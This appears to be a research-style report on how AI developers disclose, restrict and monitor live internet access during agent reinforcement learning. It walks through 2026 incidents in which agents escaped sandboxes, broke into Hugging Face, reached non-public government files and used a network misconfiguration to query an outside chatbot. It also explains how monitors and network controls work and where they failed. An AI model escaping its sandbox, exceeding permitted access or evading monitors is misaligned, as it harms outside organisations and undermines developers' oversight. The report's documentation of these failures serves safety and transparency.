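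Moonshot also reports that the agent explores more than 200 web addresses per task. This figure describes the trained agent, and the number could have grown considerably during RL. Multiplying it by a plausible 100,000 rollouts, which would give 20 million addresses, could therefore overstate how many the agent explored in training. "Explores" might also include addresses that appeared in search results but that the agent never opened.

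### Phrases that don't settle the question

OpenAI says it trained deep research on "real-world tasks requiring browser and Python tool use". Fulford's interview suggests that "real-world" refers to the sort of tasks people do at work or at home, rather than to the live web. She explains that OpenAI's early reasoning models concentrated on mathematics and science, and that her team then applied the same methods to "more real world tasks", beginning with browsing.

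A web task can be described as "real-world" even if every page is a copy. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent includes a score on WebArena, which it describes as a test of "real-world web tasks". WebArena's websites are self-hosted imitations of common kinds of site, such as a shop and a forum. Researchers built them so that agents could click and post without affecting anyone.

The terms "browser" and "browsing environment" also leave it unclear whether training used the live web, since a browser can open stored pages too. OpenResearcher's prompt called its source "web" while the tool read stored pages. OpenAI and Google could do the same, since both have large crawls.

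The table grades only the wording quoted for each agent, so a developer may have described live access somewhere else.

| Agent or model | Wording on RL | Live web access during RL |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | "hard browsing and reasoning tasks" | Inferable, mainly from an interview |
| Operator | "advanced reasoning through reinforcement learning" | Absent |
| ChatGPT agent | Virtual machines that "all visit the internet" | Stated in an interview |
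| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | "trained to reason through reinforcement learning" | Absent |
| Gemini Deep Research | "multi-step reinforcement learning for search" | Absent |
| Kimi-Researcher | "end-to-end agentic reinforcement learning" | Absent |

### What the EU's public summary asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is the closest thing to a public reporting rule on the subject. The form for this summary covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled data, user data, synthetic data and other sources, but it has no field for web requests that an agent makes during RL rollouts. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives no information about these requests.

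In the summary's section on crawled data, OpenAI names one crawler, GPTBot, and says it is designed to respect robots.txt and isn't designed to get around paywalls or CAPTCHAs. Site owners can't tell from the summary whether a training agent's browser would use the same name or follow the same rules.

The form doesn't clearly cover pages that an agent opens during RL. Because masking keeps their text out of the loss, a developer could argue that they aren't training content, even though they can affect the weights. The form also lets developers leave "dynamic datasets" out of their size estimates. Live pages might count as dynamic datasets, but the completed form doesn't define the term.

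The dates in the summary don't show whether OpenAI used live browsing in training. OpenAI gives May 2026 as the approximate end of its crawled data and 6 August 2026 as the latest date for any training data. Live browsing could explain the two months in between, but new synthetic data, user conversations or work by hired experts could explain them equally well. The crawled data also goes back to about March 2013, before OpenAI existed, so its date range doesn't only reflect GPTBot's visits.

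The Act also requires technical documentation that covers the training process, but developers supply it to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

### Reasons for silence and the case for disclosure

Competition is the most obvious reason for companies to say little. Tobin calls the team's high-quality datasets one of the "hidden keys to success", and a detailed account of the training environment could help rivals build similar datasets. That is a good reason to keep the tasks and graders secret, but a weak one for withholding whether the browser was live, since rivals already know that training can work with or without a live browser.

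Security is a more serious concern. OpenAI omits details of prompt injection attacks from the ChatGPT agent card to avoid helping future attackers. The same reasoning could apply to training, since attackers who knew which sites an agent visited during RL could plant pages there to influence what it learned. This is a reason not to publish the list of sites or the exact filters. Confirming that some rollouts used the live web would help attackers much less, and OpenAI staff have already confirmed it for ChatGPT agent.

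A developer may also think the subject doesn't belong in a system card. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 card as a report on understanding and reducing the model's risks "before deployment", and most of its tests concern what users could do with the finished model. But OpenAI promises details of "how we built deep research" in the deep research card, and the Astra card has a section on controls during internal development, so OpenAI's own practice shows that a safety report can cover training conditions. Developers may also worry that acknowledging heavy live traffic might bring complaints from website owners.

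One reason to disclose more is that those owners pay for the traffic and can't easily tell a training rollout from a request made for a customer. People assessing safety also need the information. Nakano and colleagues argued in the WebGPT paper that developers should face a higher burden of proof for web access during training as models improve. Outsiders can't judge whether a developer has met that burden without knowing what access the model had.

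A developer could state the useful facts briefly. It could say, for example, that during RL the agent used a commercial search engine and opened public pages, that it could not log in or submit forms, that its code ran offline, and that an automated monitor checked every rollout. Adding the approximate number of requests and the browser's user-agent string would answer most of a site owner's questions. None of this would reveal training tasks, grading rubrics or page addresses.

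## What incident reports of 2026 revealed about access during training

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond the access their developers had permitted. To explain these, OpenAI described parts of its training setup that its earlier system cards had left out, including whether training tasks had an internet connection and which runs it monitored.

Several of the best-known incidents happened during evaluations rather than training, so they do not show what the same models could reach during RL. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI has also described incidents in two evaluations run by outside organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, while Irregular, a security testing company, had meant to keep them offline but misconfigured the test environment.

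### Internet access in training before the July incident

OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) that it uses sandboxes for "certain training and evaluation datasets" and disables internet access for some tasks. It also described RL runs that began in May and June for several research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI did not enable internet access or communication between agents "for many of the environments" in those runs.

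The sentence covers "many" environments, not all, so some of the others probably had internet access by design. This is an inference, because the sentence combines internet access with agent communication, and an environment outside the "many" could have allowed only communication.

Turning off internet access could also leave a sandbox indirectly connected to the internet. OpenAI let models install software from an internal package service, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages. A disabled internet setting therefore shows what the developers intended the agent to reach, but not necessarily everything it could reach. That also depends on which internal services the sandbox could contact and what connections those services had.

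OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, after the July incident, it immediately stopped running frontier models (its most advanced ones) in research clusters if the runs could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. Generating RL rollouts means running the model, so the pause presumably covered some training as well as evaluations.

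On 25 September, Doan reported for Bloomberg (*Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*) that OpenAI had confirmed its models accessed information from US government websites "during training and evaluation". The sites included those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

A model in training can contact a website only through its tool calls, so the statement very likely refers to RL rollouts. But it doesn't separate training from evaluation, so the models could have visited one of these sites only in training and the other only in evaluation. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had permitted the visits. Looking up public statistics on the Census Bureau's site is an ordinary task for a research agent, but the same visit from a sandbox that should have been offline would be a security failure.

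OpenAI has therefore stated that some of its training reached live websites, but not how much. Doan's report doesn't name the models, so readers can't use it to learn what the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra leave out.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gathering data on public drug spending reached non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that the agent also opened public files. The Australian authorities say that it accessed no personal data and that the portal does not handle individual medical records or payments.

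It is unclear whether the run was training, evaluation or internal use. The date falls within the period of the May and June RL runs, and a developer might well use a question about drug spending in training. But the same question would suit an evaluation, and an employee could ask an agent for the figures as part of ordinary work. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing its models' activity, which doesn't show which type of run it was.

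Hilton's advice about tasks with real-world side effects would not have excluded this task, regardless of the setting, because the agent only had to find information.

### The August pauses

OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it ran smaller ones. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. These first changes fell short of an announced ban on internet access in all frontier training.

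OpenAI applied the new network controls to "higher-risk and untrusted workloads" and reserved the strictest protections for Astra models, which are built for cybersecurity and other cyber-related work. When OpenAI described these measures in a post on 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new environments. The post doesn't mention search tasks, so it is unclear whether a research agent could still practise on the live web at that point.

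Before the new rules, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and employees' use of frontier models, and had not monitored every training run that used tools. The new rules required monitoring for all RL runs and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's strongest models at the time. OpenAI estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

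### The September training run

By September, OpenAI was training at least one research model on search tasks in an environment meant to have no internet access. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the agent had a search tool and had to identify who wrote a blog post from clues. It used a network misconfiguration to reach an outside chatbot. Doan reports that it sent the chatbot at least 20 queries.

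News reports differ on the date. Singh's short Reuters report and IANS's *Rogue AI threat* give 2 September. OpenAI gives 20 September in a post on X, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces in full. Doan's report supports the later date, since it describes a discovery made less than a week before 26 September. The Reuters and IANS sentences are almost identical, so the two reports are probably not independent, and "2" may be "20" with a digit missing. A longer Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), gives only the month.

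After the incident, OpenAI paused training with tools for its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. OpenAI restarted frontier RL on 1 October, so this second pause lasted at most 11 days.

### What the October bar covers

OpenAI set out its policy on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The policy covers the environments where the company trains and evaluates frontier models, not where customers use released ones. A ChatGPT user's agent can therefore browse live sites even if the model behind it never did so in training.

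Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". Some evaluations may still use it. The policy applies only to frontier models, so what smaller OpenAI models could access during RL remains unclear.

OpenAI's ban on internet access covered at least some frontier training by 20 September, and the company made it public in October after strengthening the isolation. In its post on X, OpenAI describes the September model as finding a way outside an offline environment that the company had already built. IANS also describes the policy as already in place when OpenAI announced it. Several other reports imply that the ban began in October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, for example, says that OpenAI "has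 begun cutting off" access.

Business Standard reports that OpenAI's clusters still had some outside connections after July, for metrics, logging and authentication. When OpenAI later had its own agents look for weaknesses, they gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services. OpenAI says it has since fixed the software and tightened the network rules. Diario TI reports that running and monitoring experiments still requires certain connections.

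Removing those connections would be expensive. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) reports an argument from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that research teams would practically have to work inside the data centres. He doubted that the security benefit would justify the cost to a company that did this alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer added that thousands of researchers constantly create and change training environments, and that the runs need access to various tools and resources. Both objections are to full disconnection. OpenAI's policy avoids much of the difficulty by cutting off the agent while keeping connections for the people and software that run the experiments, though these connections have to be secure.

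In its post on X about its own tests, OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would notice. Outside confirmation is limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

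Engadget reports that the ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not say what those safeguards would be. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described "no live internet access" as the responsible approach to frontier training. The ban probably still held in December 2026, because OpenAI had made it open-ended only weeks earlier, but the November statement doesn't confirm that.

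In the same post, OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxes during research because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. In effect, OpenAI concluded that its frontier models did not meet the burden of proof that the WebGPT paper called for.

The table compares what OpenAI has disclosed about the two periods.

| | Research models' RL runs, May and June 2026 | Frontier training from 1 October 2026 |
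|---|---|---|
| Live internet for the agent | Off in many environments, probably on in some | Barred |
| Source of web pages | Unclear | Saved and indexed web content |
| Other connections | An internal package service with its own internet connection | Some connections for running and monitoring experiments |
| Monitoring | Focused on frontier RL, but not on every training run with tools | All frontier RL runs |

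### Search training in an "offline world"

OpenAI still has to train agents to browse because many of its recent models power products that use websites and apps on a person's behalf. It now trains them in what it calls an "offline world", a collection of indexed and cached web content. The agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments but cannot contact live sites.

For search tasks, the offline world is a fixed corpus, much like the stored web pages that Qu and colleagues used. UNN, relaying a TechCrunch report, also mentions "simulated versions of the internet". In a post on X, OpenAI says that models use the offline world to learn to use applications as well as to browse and search. The applications may be the simulated part, because a saved page can't process a booking or store what an agent typed into a form. If they are working imitations, agents can practise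 purchases without placing real orders. OpenAI's earlier accounts of ChatGPT agent did not explain how agents could do this.

OpenAI chose stored pages to reduce network exposure, unlike most teams on earlier offline projects. According to IANS, the company acknowledges that internet access helps teach browsing, but says it also gives a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect systems outside the company's control.

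Websites should also receive fewer requests during RL, since one saved copy of a page can serve every rollout that needs it. They may still receive some during data preparation, when OpenAI or a supplier collects or updates the copies.

It is uncertain how well this prepares an agent for the live web, as UNN also notes, because the published comparisons involve much smaller models and few test the kind of work OpenAI's agents do. Another difficulty is that if the collection doesn't contain the answer to a question, the agent can't earn the reward by searching as intended, which makes prohibited routes more attractive. In the September run, Diario TI reports, the agent looked elsewhere after the search tool returned nothing useful. A developer could reduce this risk by adding the relevant pages to the collection beforehand, as Li and colleagues did for OpenResearcher.

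### Anthropic's restriction on evaluations

On 9 October, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a narrower restriction that limited live internet access across its internal evaluations. It had found that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped using others.

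The reported restriction applies to evaluations, with no mention of RL. Anthropic also announced that it is removing or correcting training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions, and that its continuing review of transcripts includes training environments. The first measure changes what the model learns without changing what it can access. The second implies that Anthropic keeps at least some records of training rollouts, which could eventually be used to count how many contacted live sites.

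Doan also lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models caused breaches, but a breach alone isn't evidence of how a company connects its training runs to the internet.

### Delays in detection and notification

The time between an incident and its discovery fell sharply over the year, at least in the cases with published dates.

| Incident | Setting | When OpenAI noticed | When OpenAI told others |
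|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed internet access, late May | Training | A team saw it in late May | In its public account of 26 August, if not earlier |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Unclear | 11 August, 54 days later | It told the Australian government on 10 September, another 30 days later |
| Hugging Face break-in, from 11 July | Evaluation | An alert on 19 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | It disclosed its involvement on 21 July |
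| Outside chatbot, 20 September | Training | Within 15 minutes | It published a report on 25 September |

In the first case, a team at OpenAI saw the disallowed access in late May, but OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications when its security team opened an incident on 5 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and the Hugging Face break-in began within days. A developer's statement that it logs or even reads its rollouts is therefore weaker evidence of control than it sounds, unless the developer also explains who can stop a run and how they find out about a problem.

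Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the September run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI expected it to. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. If that rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long.

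OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but a new kind of incident would be a harder test, because OpenAI had used its investigation of this one to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved.

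After the September incident, OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitors had rated some of them less serious than it expected. Mediafax reports that some alerts were discounted because the agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. Those requests still count as network exposure, so a total that includes only successful lookups would be too low.

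Around the time of the September pause, OpenAI had also notified dozens of other organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it expected its review to take several months. Singh reports that the number had passed 100 by 23 October. These totals don't separate training from evaluation or internal use, so they don't show how many of the organisations received requests from a training run.
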